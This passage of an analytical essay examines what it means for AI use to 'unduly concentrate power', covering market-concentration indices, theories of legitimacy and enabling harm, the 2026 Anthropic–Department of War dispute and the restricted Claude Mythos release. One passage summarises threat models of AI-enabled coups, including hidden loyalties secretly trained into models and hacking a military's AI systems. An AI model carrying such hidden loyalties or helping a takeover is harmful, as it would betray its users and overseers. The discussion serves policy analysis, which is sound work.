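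Any measure also depends on what the developer chooses to count. In the running example, ten vetted firms with equal shares have an HHI of 10 × 10², or 1,000, and a single government has the maximum of 10,000. Release to everyone has an HHI of almost zero if we count users, but if everyone rents the model from the developer and we count providers, the HHI is 10,000. Counting providers also gives the ten firms a score of 10,000, because they all depend on the developer for the model.

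Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, argues that across the industry, customers may have several models to choose from, but those models may all depend on the same cloud service or chip supplier. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia had 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026. That share alone puts the market's Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), a measure of concentration, at 6,889 or more, however many companies build models with the chips.

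### An index with several dimensions

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, in *The AI Power Disparity Index*, propose a measure of power instead of market share. They build on Dahl's four-part analysis of the power one actor, A, has over another, B. The bases of A's power are its resources, such as money, data or computing capacity. The means are the ways A uses them, such as passing a law or withdrawing a service. The scope is the range of B's behaviour that A can affect, and the degree is how far A can change the probability of each response. Kim and colleagues add how burdensome it is for A to exert influence and for B to comply.

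Kim and colleagues propose an index that starts with four groups: academia, civil society, the technology sector and government. Each group has some power over each of the other three, which makes 12 relationships. With six dimensions for each relationship, the index would need at least 72 entries, and more if it distinguished between companies such as Google and a start-up with five employees. Nobody has filled in the entries yet, and Kim and colleagues recommend using the Delphi method to settle what each one should measure.

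They warn that the dimensions may not be comparable. This matters because the ranking of two actors can depend on how the dimensions are weighted. Suppose a government scores 9 out of 10 for means, because it can pass laws, and 3 for bases, because it has few chips. A company scores 4 for means and 9 for bases. If the two dimensions count equally, the company is more powerful, by 6.5 to 6. If means count for 60% of the total, the government is more powerful, by 6.6 to 6.

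Adding up these scores combines dimensions of one actor's power rather than many people's values, so it is not the kind of aggregation that caused trouble for "the benefit of all". Arrow's theorem can still apply, with dimensions in place of voters, if each dimension only ranks actors by power. One way out of the theorem is to let a single ranking always prevail. This would be unfair if the ranking were one person's, but it might be quite reasonable for one dimension, for instance by ranking actors on military force first and using money only to break ties.

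Choosing the weights still depends on people's values. A trade unionist and a general will probably disagree about whether control of jobs matters more than control of drones, and a panel of experts that reaches a compromise has combined its members' value judgments. A developer can avoid much of this by reporting the dimensions separately. This gives it a useful profile of each customer's power, but no single number to compare with a limit.

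### Four tests for "undue"

The word "unduly" implies that some concentrations of power are acceptable. For example, a central bank has a monopoly on issuing its country's banknotes, and a court of final appeal has the last word on what the law means. Four things could distinguish such cases from the ones the clause forbids: how large the power is, how its holder got it, whether the holder answers to anyone, and whether other people can take it back.

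Size is the easiest to check, and American merger policy relies on it heavily. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), officials following the 2010 guidelines presumed that a merger between competitors was illegal if it left a Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) above 2,500 and raised the index by more than 200. The 2023 guidelines lowered these thresholds to 1,800 and 100. They also apply the presumption to a merger that creates a firm with more than 30% of the market and raises the index by more than 100.

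Vedder's *FTC and DOJ Affirm Commitment to Biden Era Merger Guidelines*, a law firm's note, reports that both federal agencies decided in February 2025, after the change of government, to keep the 2023 thresholds but left room to revise them later. The thresholds still appear to be in force, and in 2026 reformers in California were debating whether to put the same HHI test into state law.

Suppose two firms with 10% each merge in a market where four others have 20% each. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which measures market concentration, rises from 1,800 to 2,000. US officials would not have presumed this merger illegal in 2022, but since late 2023 they would. The merger would give the firms the same power in either year, so a size limit of this kind depends on a decision about how cautious to be. A developer would have to make that decision before it saw the customer.

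A size limit would also wrongly count the central bank's power as undue, and it would miss an engineer who secretly trains a widely used model to obey her. She might be able to bring down a government despite having no market share.

Stead and Hobbs set a very high threshold for size. They call AI-driven concentration extreme when AI gives one actor or a small group enough power to "severely disempower a majority of people", in a way that becomes entrenched and that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse. They seem to mean a majority of everyone alive, since they describe the risk as global. If so, a dictator who used AI to seize India, with about a sixth of the world's population, would not meet their definition. That suits their research, which aims to identify the very worst scenarios, but a developer that used the definition for the Charter could help with almost any national coup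 without breaking its pledge.

A second way to judge this is by how someone gained the power. Nozick held that a distribution of property is just if people acquired and transferred everything in it justly, however unequal it is. On this view, a developer that trained the best model with its own money and talent has done nothing wrong by being ahead.

Nozick argued that nobody may take the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever they like, because this leaves other people worse off than if nobody had claimed it. But he thought a medical researcher who invents a new drug and refuses to sell it takes nothing from anyone, since the drug would not exist without the researcher. A developer that keeps its model to itself resembles the researcher, while one that buys up most of the world's AI chips, as OpenAI's founders hoped to do on a smaller scale with Cerebras, is closer to the water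 hole's owner.

Coups are the clearest case of power gained wrongly. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, describes three ways advanced AI could make them easier. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse orders, with AI systems loyal to them alone. Someone could build hidden loyalties into systems that appear to serve everybody. Or a small group could have exclusive access to abilities such as hacking, weapons design and strategic planning that let it overpower everyone else. 80,000 Hours describes similar routes and adds that an attacker might hack an army's AI systems to disable them or turn them on the government.

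Judging power by its origin is a problem because someone can gain exclusive access lawfully. In our example, a single government would get it by signing a contract, and the developer would get it by releasing nothing. A developer that asked only whether its customer had obtained the model legally would never refuse such a deal, and by the time anyone used the access for a coup, the developer would already have supplied what the coup needed.

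### Power that answers to someone

Pettit's republican idea of freedom deals with this better because it concerns what the holder of power can do. In *Republicanism* (1997), he defined "domination" as the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in someone's choices. His standard example is a slave with a kind master. The master may never give a harsh order, but the slave still has to keep him in a good mood because he could give one tomorrow.

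Stead and Hobbs say that AI-derived power causes harm only once it is exercised. A government that had an exclusive licence for a model capable of crushing all opposition, but never used it, would not meet their definition. On Pettit's account, that government would still dominate its citizens, because newspaper editors and opposition politicians would know it had the model. Pettit's account also suits the developer better, because the developer has to decide before the government uses the model.

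Whether a concentration of power is undue then depends on what makes power arbitrary, and Pettit changed his answer to that question. In 1997 he wrote that interference is not arbitrary if something forces the person interfering to track the interests and ideas of the people affected. To apply this, a developer would need some view of what those people's interests are, and so at least a small theory of what benefits them. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), he argued instead that a government doesn't dominate its citizens if they share equally in controlling what it does. A developer can check for elections, independent courts and a free press without deciding whether the government's policies are good for anyone.

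Pettit's critics think his idea of domination covers too much. Thomas Simpson argued in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017) that a large enough group of people could always band together and interfere with anyone, so if the capacity to interfere is enough for domination, everyone is dominated everywhere. By the same reasoning, the ten vetted firms would count as dominating others because they could form a cartel. Others, including Matthew Kramer, hold that what matters is how probable interference is. A developer could accept part of this criticism and disregard power that many independent people could use only if they first organised. The ten firms would have to agree to form a cartel, keep it secret and not cheat on it, whereas a single licensee could interfere just by changing its mind.

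Marciniak gives a more practical list for private companies. He thinks human rights are most at risk when four conditions coincide: people need the service to take part in economic or social life, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and nobody can get them effectively reviewed. He does not consider size wrong in itself. A company that lets a model decide who gets a mortgage might meet all four conditions, even if the model is accurate. If applicants can see the reasons, appeal to someone independent and borrow elsewhere, the company has much less power over them, even if its market share is the same.

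The last test is whether people can take the power back. Most people who accept strong emergency powers do so on the condition that they are temporary. The Roman republic let a dictator hold such powers for up to six months. In 44 BC Julius Caesar became dictator for life, and a group of senators who had no lawful way left to remove him killed him.

An expiry date does little to limit power if the holder can ignore it, and Stead and Hobbs describe why ignoring it may become easier. Rulers have always depended on generals, officials and spies who could turn against them, and on ordinary people who could strike, stop paying or refuse to fight. If AI systems do all this work, a ruler who stays on after the licence expires may not need anyone's cooperation.

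The developer's choices affect whether a government's access to a model can be reversed. If the developer gives the government a copy of the model, it can never take the copy back. If it runs the model on its own computers, it can cut the government off when the licence ends. But it can also do so at any other time, and the developer, unlike the government, was not elected. So it matters who can reverse the arrangement as well as whether anyone can.

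Permanence alone doesn't make an arrangement undue. Germany's constitution forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity. Voters can't lawfully reverse this ban, but it gives nobody power over them and is meant to stop anyone from getting such power.

From these points, a developer could define a use of AI as unduly concentrating power if it gives someone power over many other people who have no lawful procedure, outside the holder's control, for finding out how the holder uses the power, challenging it and taking it back. The size of the power and the way its holder gained it still count as evidence. A man who took office in a coup has usually shut the courts that could remove him, and customers of a firm with 90% of a market will struggle to leave it.

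### How two American laws use the word

American law has used "undue" to describe concentration for decades, sometimes to mean just "more than the benefits justify" and sometimes in a different sense.

In 1961 the US Justice Department sued to block a merger between the second- and third-largest banks in Philadelphia. The Supreme Court found that the merged bank would have at least 30% of commercial banking in the city and the counties around it, and that the share of the two largest banks would rise from about 44% to 59%. In *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), the Court held that a merger is presumed illegal if it gives a firm "an undue percentage share" of the market and significantly increases concentration. The banks could overcome that presumption only with clear evidence that the merger was unlikely to harm competition.

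The Court decided that a 30% market share was enough to be "undue" but didn't set a minimum, though it noted that several economists had suggested 20% or 25%. It also had to choose which market to measure, and it called the four-county area "a workable compromise". Counting every bank that competed for the largest corporate customers would have made the merger look insignificant, while counting only the banks that the smallest borrowers could reach might have meant that the two banks didn't compete.

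The banks argued that merging would let them make bigger loans, compete with New York's largest banks and bring business to Philadelphia. *Merger Enforcement Sixty Years After Philadelphia National Bank*, Kanter's speech on the ruling's anniversary, quotes the Court's answer that an illegal merger is not saved because it may be beneficial "on some ultimate reckoning of social or economic debits and credits". The Court added that Congress had already made that value choice when it passed the law, so judges should not make it again.

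The judges looked at market structure, asked whether the banks could show that competition would survive, and refused to consider anything else. This is very close to how a side constraint works, and a developer could treat the clause on power in the same way. If a government argued that an exclusive licence would help it compete with a rival state, the developer would reply that this argument, even if true, does not justify the licence.

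The California Law Revision Commission's *Draft Language Options for Mergers and Acquisitions* (2026) traces how the ruling lost some of its force from the 1970s, as courts were influenced by the Chicago School, a group of scholars who wanted antitrust law to focus on price, output and efficiency. The Congressional Research Service notes that some lower courts now read the statute as mainly about economic welfare. Congress also made an exception for banks. According to Kanter, regulators may approve a bank merger that harms competition if the harm is "clearly outweighed" by the convenience and needs of the community. A limit that excludes benefits from consideration seems to come under steady pressure from people who have benefits to offer.

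The Bank Holding Company Act uses the phrase "undue concentration of resources" in two ways. Under the text in OpenJurist's *12 USC 1843*, the Federal Reserve Board may end a bank owner's permission to keep running an older business if this is necessary to prevent undue concentration. The Act lists no benefits for the Board to weigh against that concentration. But when a bank's owner applies to enter certain new lines of business, the Board must consider whether the public can expect benefits, such as greater convenience or efficiency, that outweigh possible adverse effects, including undue concentration of resources.

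This second use is evidence against the view that "undue" involves weighing benefits. The Act allows the Board to find a concentration undue and then approve it anyway because the benefits are greater. If a concentration were undue only when its benefits failed to justify it, the Board would have nothing left to weigh after finding it undue. So "undue" has to mean something that the Board can recognise before it weighs the benefits.

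That finding has a different effect under each law. In the Philadelphia case, it decided the matter unless the banks could rebut it, while under the Board's test it is one of several harms weighed against benefits. The Charter's sentence resembles the Philadelphia rule because it makes no exception for uses with large enough benefits.

### Legitimate power or benefit

The clause therefore seems to need a theory of legitimate power but not a theory of benefit. This view faces two serious objections.

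Some accounts of legitimacy depend on benefit. Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that one person normally has legitimate authority over another if the second would better follow the reasons that apply to them by obeying than by deciding for themselves. A pilot has this kind of authority over passengers. If a government's model knew better than its citizens how they should save, eat and work, Raz's account might support its authority in those matters, and the developer couldn't judge whether it did without knowing what is good for people. Raz also thought that in some matters it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide well. A developer that wants to avoid a theory of benefit should therefore choose an account based on control, like Pettit's later one, and say so publicly.

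The other objection is that citizens who share control of their government equally still have to combine their views, and Arrow's theorem applies to whatever rule they use. This is true, but the citizens do the combining. The developer only has to establish that they have a procedure, that it is free, and that the losers have a real chance of winning next time. Similarly, a bank can check that a customer's company has a properly elected board without judging whom the shareholders should have elected.

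People will still disagree about which procedures are good enough. The leaders of a one-party state may say that they answer to the people through the party, and a developer that refuses them a licence is taking sides. The developer can use outside assessments, such as those of V-Dem, a research project whose experts rate how democratic each country is, but those experts also had to decide what democracy requires. The developer therefore still relies on a disputed theory of legitimate power, but this is better than relying on a disputed account of everything that makes human life go well, because it involves settling far fewer questions.

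The running example shows how differently the two readings of "undue" work.

| Who gets the model | Undue if the benefits don't justify it | Undue if those affected can't see, challenge and end it |
|---|---|---|
| One elected government | Depends on how much its security and drug research are worth | Depends on its courts and parliament, and on what it can do to foreigners |
| Ten vetted firms | Depends on prices, safety and the quality of their products | Acceptable if customers can switch and a regulator can investigate |
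| Everyone, through the developer | Probably acceptable, unless misuse is common | Acceptable if users have other providers and can appeal |
| No one, with use in-house | Acceptable if the developer does enough good with it | Undue, unless outsiders can inspect and stop what it does |

For the single government, the developer can check whether parliament will see the contract, whether a judge can forbid the use of the model against a citizen, and whether the licence lapses unless a later parliament renews it. If all three are true, citizens control this power as much as they control most of what their government does. If the contract is secret and has no end date, the developer should refuse, even if the government has won every election fairly.

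People abroad are a harder case. A government with 60 million citizens doesn't answer to the other eight billion people, but a pledge to humanity covers them too. The government gains little power over them if the licence only lets it repair its own insecure software. But if the licence lets it break into any hospital or bank in the world, billions of people come under a power they can't vote out or take to court, which makes the licence undue on the definition above, however democratic the government is.

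Every strong army may fail the same test, but the clause is about uses that concentrate power further, and a developer isn't responsible for the armies that already exist. The test also doesn't rule out all work for armed forces, since some of it gives them no new power over anyone.

The readings differ most on the last row of the table. Suppose our developer licenses the model to no one, uses it to discover drugs and trade on the stock market, and gives half the profits to hospitals. This might be the best of the four options if we judge by benefits. But nobody outside the company knows what else the model is doing, no customer can leave, and no voter or court has been told enough to object. Keeping a dangerous model away from criminals may justify withholding it from the public, but it doesn't justify hiding the company's own use of the model from inspectors with the authority to stop that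 use.

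## Judging what a developer enables and how much risk it may take

Customers, rather than the developer, are responsible for most uses of a model. For example, a government might license a model and use it to spy on its citizens. The developer's part is still covered by OpenAI's Charter, which promises to avoid "enabling" harmful uses as well as to avoid doing harm directly. To apply that promise, a reader has to know when a sale counts as enabling and how likely the harmful use must be before the developer has to refuse the sale.

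### Doing, enabling and allowing

In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of Double Effect* (1967), Philippa Foot pointed out that "allowing" something can mean either not stopping it or removing an obstacle that was holding it back. The second is close to enabling it. She also argued that the duty not to injure people is generally stricter than the duty to help them.

Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland, in *Responding to Global Poverty* (2016), distinguish enabling harm from doing it and allowing it. Suppose somebody is lying at the bottom of a hill. A person who pushes a cart down the hill at them does harm. If the cart is already rolling towards a rock that would stop it, a person who removes the rock enables harm. A person who watches the cart roll, and could have put a rock in its path, allows harm. Barry and Øverland think people must sacrifice more to avoid enabling harm than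 to prevent it, but less than to avoid doing it.

A sale differs from the rock because the customer still has to decide to do something harmful. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued in *Causation in the Law* (1959) that a free, deliberate and informed act by a second person usually breaks the causal link between the first person's act and the harm. A developer could use this argument to deny that it ever causes what its customers do, but not to escape the Charter's promise, because enabling always leaves the final act to someone else.

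Fiona Woollard's *Doing and Allowing Harm* (2015) offers a developer a better excuse. She thinks it matters who owns the obstacle that was preventing the harm. Someone who removes a rock that the victim put there does harm, but someone who takes back their own rock, to which the victim had no claim, merely allows it. A developer that switches off its own safety filter for a customer might say that the filter was its own, so it only allowed any harm that followed. However, a public pledge arguably gives other people a claim to the filter, since they may have relied on the developer to keep it running.

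### What to ask before a sale

A seller's responsibility depends heavily on what the seller knew. In 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried Bruno Tesch, whose firm had supplied the pesticide Zyklon B to Auschwitz. Zyklon B was ordinarily used to kill lice, so the prosecution had to show that Tesch knew the SS was killing people with it. The court sentenced him and his deputy to death but acquitted a technician who had no influence over the sales.

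A developer with hundreds of millions of users knows that some of them will commit crimes with its help, much as a car maker knows that some drivers will kill. That knowledge is more general than Tesch's. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court rejected a claim that social media companies had aided a terrorist attack by Islamic State. The companies knew the group used their platforms, but they had offered it the same service as everyone else and had no particular connection with the attack. A developer that negotiates a licence with one government is closer to Tesch's position, because it can ask what the government wants the model for, and it shouldn't escape responsibility by not asking.

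The developer should also ask whether the customer could get the same thing elsewhere. Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons but is offered a job developing them. If George refuses, a keener chemist will take the job. If enabling means making possible what was otherwise impossible, George enables nothing by accepting.

But two rival developers could each say this about the other, and the customer would end up with both models. A better test compares the sale with what the customer can get from sources that nobody can now withdraw, such as a published textbook or a model whose weights anyone can already download. A rival's willingness to sell doesn't count, because the rival can also refuse.

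Small contributions are also hard to judge. In a 1975 paper, Jonathan Glover imagined a hundred bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a bowl of a hundred beans. If each bandit takes one bowl, each clearly harms someone. If each instead takes one bean from every bowl, no bandit makes a noticeable difference to anyone, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that it's a mistake to count a very small contribution as zero.

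A developer makes a mistake if it judges each request separately. There may be nothing wrong with a request to summarise one person's purchases and journeys, but a customer that makes the same request about 300 million people is running a surveillance programme. So the developer has to look at everything a customer does with the model, and at what its other products already do for that customer.

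### Any chance of harm, or only certain harm

When a developer makes a sale, it can only estimate how likely the sale is to lead to harm. A rule that it must refuse whenever there is any chance of grave harm would stop it from releasing even a spelling checker, which might help someone write a convincing ransom note. But if it had to refuse only when harm was certain, it could sell to a terrorist group, because the police might arrest the group before it attacked anyone.

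Nozick saw this problem in his own theory. In chapter 4 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he asked how small a chance of violating someone's rights still counts as a violation, and doubted that a theory of natural rights could draw the line in a principled way. He considered letting people take some risks provided they compensate anyone they harm. This may work for a factory that damages its neighbours' crops, but no developer could compensate the victims of a pandemic. Setting the compensation also requires knowing how much money would leave a person no worse off, which takes a theory of benefit.

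In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), Frank Jackson and Michael Smith turned the difficulty into an objection to a theory that forbids killing an innocent person, however many lives it would save. They imagine a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. Someone can stop him only by shooting him. The theory permits this if he means to kill them and forbids it if he is innocent, but nobody is sure which is true.

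The theory could permit shooting the skier if he is likely enough to be guilty, say at least 95%. Suppose two skiers on different slopes each threaten ten people, and each is independently 96% likely to be guilty. The theory would then permit each shot but seem to forbid taking both, because the chance that both skiers are guilty is 0.96 × 0.96, or about 92%.

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied in *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty* (2008) that a constraint protects each individual separately. The person with the gun must have strong enough evidence against each skier. With that evidence, neither skier has a complaint, and the pair does not count as a third victim.

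Sergio Tenenbaum argues in *Action, Deontology, and Risk* (2017) that killing someone and doing something with a small risk of killing someone, such as driving to work, are different kinds of action and need different principles. He therefore rejects the assumption that a risky act is a forbidden act scaled down by its probability. If he is right, a developer can't derive its rule about risk from its rule about harm. It has to write a separate rule, and Tenenbaum's argument doesn't establish where to set the limit.

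### A hundred releases

Suppose our developer releases a model only if the release has less than a 1% chance of leading to a catastrophe. Over some years it makes 100 releases, each with an independent 0.5% chance. Every release is within the limit, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%.

The reply that worked for the two skiers is much less helpful here. If each release endangered a different town, nobody would face a risk above 0.5%, and Aboodi, Borer and Enoch could say that no individual has a complaint about the series. But a global catastrophe threatens the same people with each release. Each person faces a 39% chance of catastrophe overall, and so has a complaint about the series even if not about any single release.

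The developer can deal with this by setting a limit for the whole series. To keep the total risk from 100 independent releases within 1%, it would have to hold each one to about 0.01%, or one in 10,000. This adds up one person's risks over time rather than different people's losses, so it doesn't bring back the aggregation that the negative reading was supposed to avoid.

A limit on the series of releases also has problems. If ten developers each allow themselves a 1% risk, the total is nearly 10%, so they would need to share a limit, which one company can't arrange through its own pledge. The total also depends on how the risks are related. If all 100 releases depend on one uncertain fact, such as whether a certain kind of pathogen is possible to make, they could be all safe or all dangerous, and the combined chance could be as low as 0.5%. Nobody can measure a one-in-10,000 chance of an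 event that has never happened.

The Charter gives no figure for acceptable risk, though it suggests one for when OpenAI would assist a rival project, with a typical trigger being "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". In his April 2026 principles, Altman promises "erring on the side of caution" under uncertainty and describes how OpenAI learned to release systems step by step. He now calls the company's nervousness about releasing GPT-2, a 2019 language model, "a misplaced worry". But a release with a 0.5% chance of catastrophe turns out fine 199 times in 200, so a good outcome is weak evidence that the worry was misplaced.

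### The paralysis argument

Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill argue in *The Paralysis Argument* (2021) that constraints against doing harm would forbid almost everything people do. Someone who drives to the shops slightly delays other drivers. This changes when some people conceive, and therefore which children they have. Those children and their descendants will cause some deaths that would not otherwise have happened, and prevent others.

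Suppose the trip leads to a thousand deaths over the centuries and prevents a thousand others. These would cancel out if only the total mattered, but on most theories that include constraints, causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. If it is twice as bad, the deaths the trip causes count as 2,000 against the 1,000 it prevents, and the driver should have stayed at home. The same reasoning applies to nearly every other trip, so it leads to the absurd conclusion that people should do as little as possible.

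The argument is a particular problem for a pledge not to enable harm. A defender of ordinary constraints could try to exclude deaths that result from other people's choices, but a ban on enabling harm is meant to cover harm that results from those choices.

Mogensen and MacAskill think the most promising response is to accept a very demanding duty to improve the long-term future, so that the expected good outweighs the harm. For a developer, this would turn a list of prohibitions back into a duty to benefit humanity.

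A defender of the negative reading would do better to ask whose risk an act raises on the available evidence. As far as anyone can tell, a trip to the shops makes no particular person more likely to die early in a distant accident, so nobody has a complaint about those effects. A model that gives clear instructions for making a pathogen does raise people's risk. The hundred releases failed this same individual standard, and applying it requires only evidence about how people might use the model, not a forecast of the next thousand years.

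### Anthropic's two exceptions

In 2026 two developers had to decide what uses to allow the same customer, the US Department of War (the government's current name for the Department of Defense). The department had been using versions of Anthropic's model Claude. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for the department permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two prohibitions.

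In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive gave different kinds of reasons for the two exceptions. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble these "individually innocuous" pieces into a picture of anyone's life. The pieces matter in combination, as the beans do in Glover's example. Amodei's main objection to fully autonomous weapons was that current models aren't reliable enough, and he accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence.

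On 24 February the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told Amodei that the department had many other suppliers, none of whom would hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which lets the department exclude a supplier, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide the model without the restrictions. Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) repeated that the company supported all other lawful uses of AI for national security.

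The formal letter, which arrived on 4 March, was narrower than Hegseth's announcement. Amodei wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the letter affected customers only where they used Claude as a direct part of a contract with the department.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on the day of Trump's order. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines and quotes part of the contract, which lets the department use the system "for all lawful purposes". On 2 March OpenAI added stronger language on surveillance.

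| Use | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's stated red line | OpenAI's contract, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No mass domestic surveillance | No intentional surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Autonomous weapons | No fully autonomous weapons for now | No directing of autonomous weapons | No independent directing of them where law, regulation or department policy requires human control |
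| High-stakes automated decisions | No exception sought | None, such as "social credit" | None where the same rules require a human to approve the decision |

The red line on weapons is unconditional, but the contract forbids only what other rules already forbid. If the department later required less human control, the contract might allow uses it now forbids. OpenAI answers that the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today. The part it published gives a date for the department's directive on autonomous weapons and names several laws that restrict surveillance, but it doesn't require the department to ignore later changes to the directive or those laws.

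Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* objects that the US government has stretched what is "technically legal" to cover sweeping surveillance programmes. The March amendment partly addresses this objection by mentioning purchased data, which was Amodei's example. But the amendment still covers only "intentional" or "deliberate" surveillance, so the department could argue that information it gathered about Americans while pursuing a foreign target was incidental.

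OpenAI relies more on control of the system than on wording. The model runs only in the cloud, with safety software that OpenAI operates and can update, and OpenAI staff with security clearance take part in the work. OpenAI says this lets it verify that the department respects the red lines, and that it could end the contract after a breach. It also argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the device. Keeping the model in the cloud makes such weapons harder to build, but a weapon with a data link could still take instructions from a distant server.

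Anthropic had stricter wording than OpenAI but much less control. The California court found that Anthropic's limits were purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't see the department's prompts, and it couldn't alter or shut down a model once the department had it. It would therefore have struggled to learn of a breach. OpenAI is more likely to notice a breach, so it has less excuse for missing one.

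### Where matters stand

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the department had used two statutes. On 27 August 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, though the department remained free to choose another supplier. CBS News reported in *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* that the judge barred the government from enforcing the measures.

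On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled 2–1 for the department in the other case. Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the decision lets the department keep removing Claude and bar its use for defence work. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude not to carry out tasks the contract allowed. The finding in California that Anthropic can't change a deployed model doesn't fully answer this concern, since the company could still train the next model differently.

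Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's database entry, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

The department has been replacing Claude, and Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported on 11 September that it had nearly finished doing so for classified work. If Anthropic refused in order to keep the department from using capable AI in these ways, the refusal achieved little by itself, though it may have helped OpenAI get better terms. If the two exceptions were limits on Anthropic's own conduct, the company kept to them, and the existence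 of other suppliers was no reason to give way.

Anthropic kept to them, and presented evidence in court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars as a result. On Barry and Øverland's view, if refusing would cost a person enough, they may enable a harm that they would still have to avoid doing themselves. The Charter makes no exception for cost, so a developer bound by it would have to refuse whatever the cost or admit that it had broken its promise.

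### A named prohibition and the general clause

Anthropic isn't bound by OpenAI's Charter, but the department's demand is a good test of how the Charter's clause compares with a named prohibition. The named prohibition let Anthropic decide by reading the contract. A licence for "all lawful uses" would have permitted surveillance with purchased data, so Anthropic couldn't sign it. The radio station WFMD quoted a Pentagon spokesman as saying that the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic could refuse even if it believed him, because its rule was about what the contract allowed, not what the department was likely to do.

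The Charter's clause requires much more of a developer. It would first have to estimate how likely the surveillance was, with no figure for what likelihood is too high. It would then have to decide whether this kind of surveillance unduly concentrates power. It probably does, because people can't challenge a secret programme. But the department could reply that Congress and the courts oversee it, and the two sides could argue for months. Autonomous weapons are even harder to judge. If the objection is that they are unreliable, the developer has to say how many mistaken killings would be too many.

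The named prohibitions, however, leave a large gap. Both companies' surveillance rules protect Americans, and Anthropic expressly supports lawful foreign intelligence work. A programme that tracked everyone in Brazil would break neither company's rules. The Charter's promise is to humanity, so Brazilians count as much as Americans. They also have even less chance of voting the programme's operators out.

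The general clause also gives the developer more power over its customer. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. One of his officials said Anthropic had wanted the department to call it in real time for permission to depart from a red line, but the California court found no evidence that the company had sought control over operations beyond its usage policy. Amodei said the two exceptions concerned broad areas of use, not operational decisions. An exclusion fixed before both sides sign leaves the company little to decide later. Hegseth's complaint would be much stronger if a contract prohibited any use that "harms humanity" and left the company to interpret those words during a war.

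Before negotiations begin, a developer can use the general clause to write its list of named prohibitions and check that list for gaps, such as the one about foreigners. It can then put the list in the contract and use it to judge the customer's demands.

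## Resolving conflicts between the two prohibitions

A developer with a clear list of prohibitions can still struggle to decide who gets a new model, because wide release makes misuse more likely and restricted release can concentrate power. Anthropic had to make this choice in 2026 with a model called Claude Mythos.

### Who got Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, because it was so much more capable than earlier models. Only participants in a programme for securing important software could use it. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, eleven outside organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, joined at the launch, and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. The model had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to a program's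 makers.

In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepted Anthropic's argument that the software industry needed time to prepare. If attackers and defenders get a model like Claude Mythos on the same day, attackers have an advantage, because a fix protects nobody until users install it.

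The computer scientist Andy Konwinski argues against restricted access in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, though he doesn't mention Mythos. He takes the danger of cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously but objects to a "permissioned frontier", where researchers need a private company's consent to work with the best systems. He thinks this makes AI less safe as well as less free, since medicine and aviation became safer partly because many people could look for mistakes. He proposes a research commons with enough computing power and public money for independent scientists to work at the frontier.

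This would help researchers, but somebody would still have to decide who may join the commons and what they may do there. Moving that decision from a company to a more public body is an improvement only if that body answers to more people.

Under the test proposed earlier, restricting access to a model doesn't concentrate power unduly if people outside the arrangement can inspect, challenge and end it. Fifty organisations that use a model to repair their own software gain little power over anyone. Anthropic's position was more doubtful, because it picked the organisations and American law gave no outside body the job of reviewing its choice. A developer can therefore avoid some conflicts between the two prohibitions by restricting a model and letting outsiders check how it chooses the users.

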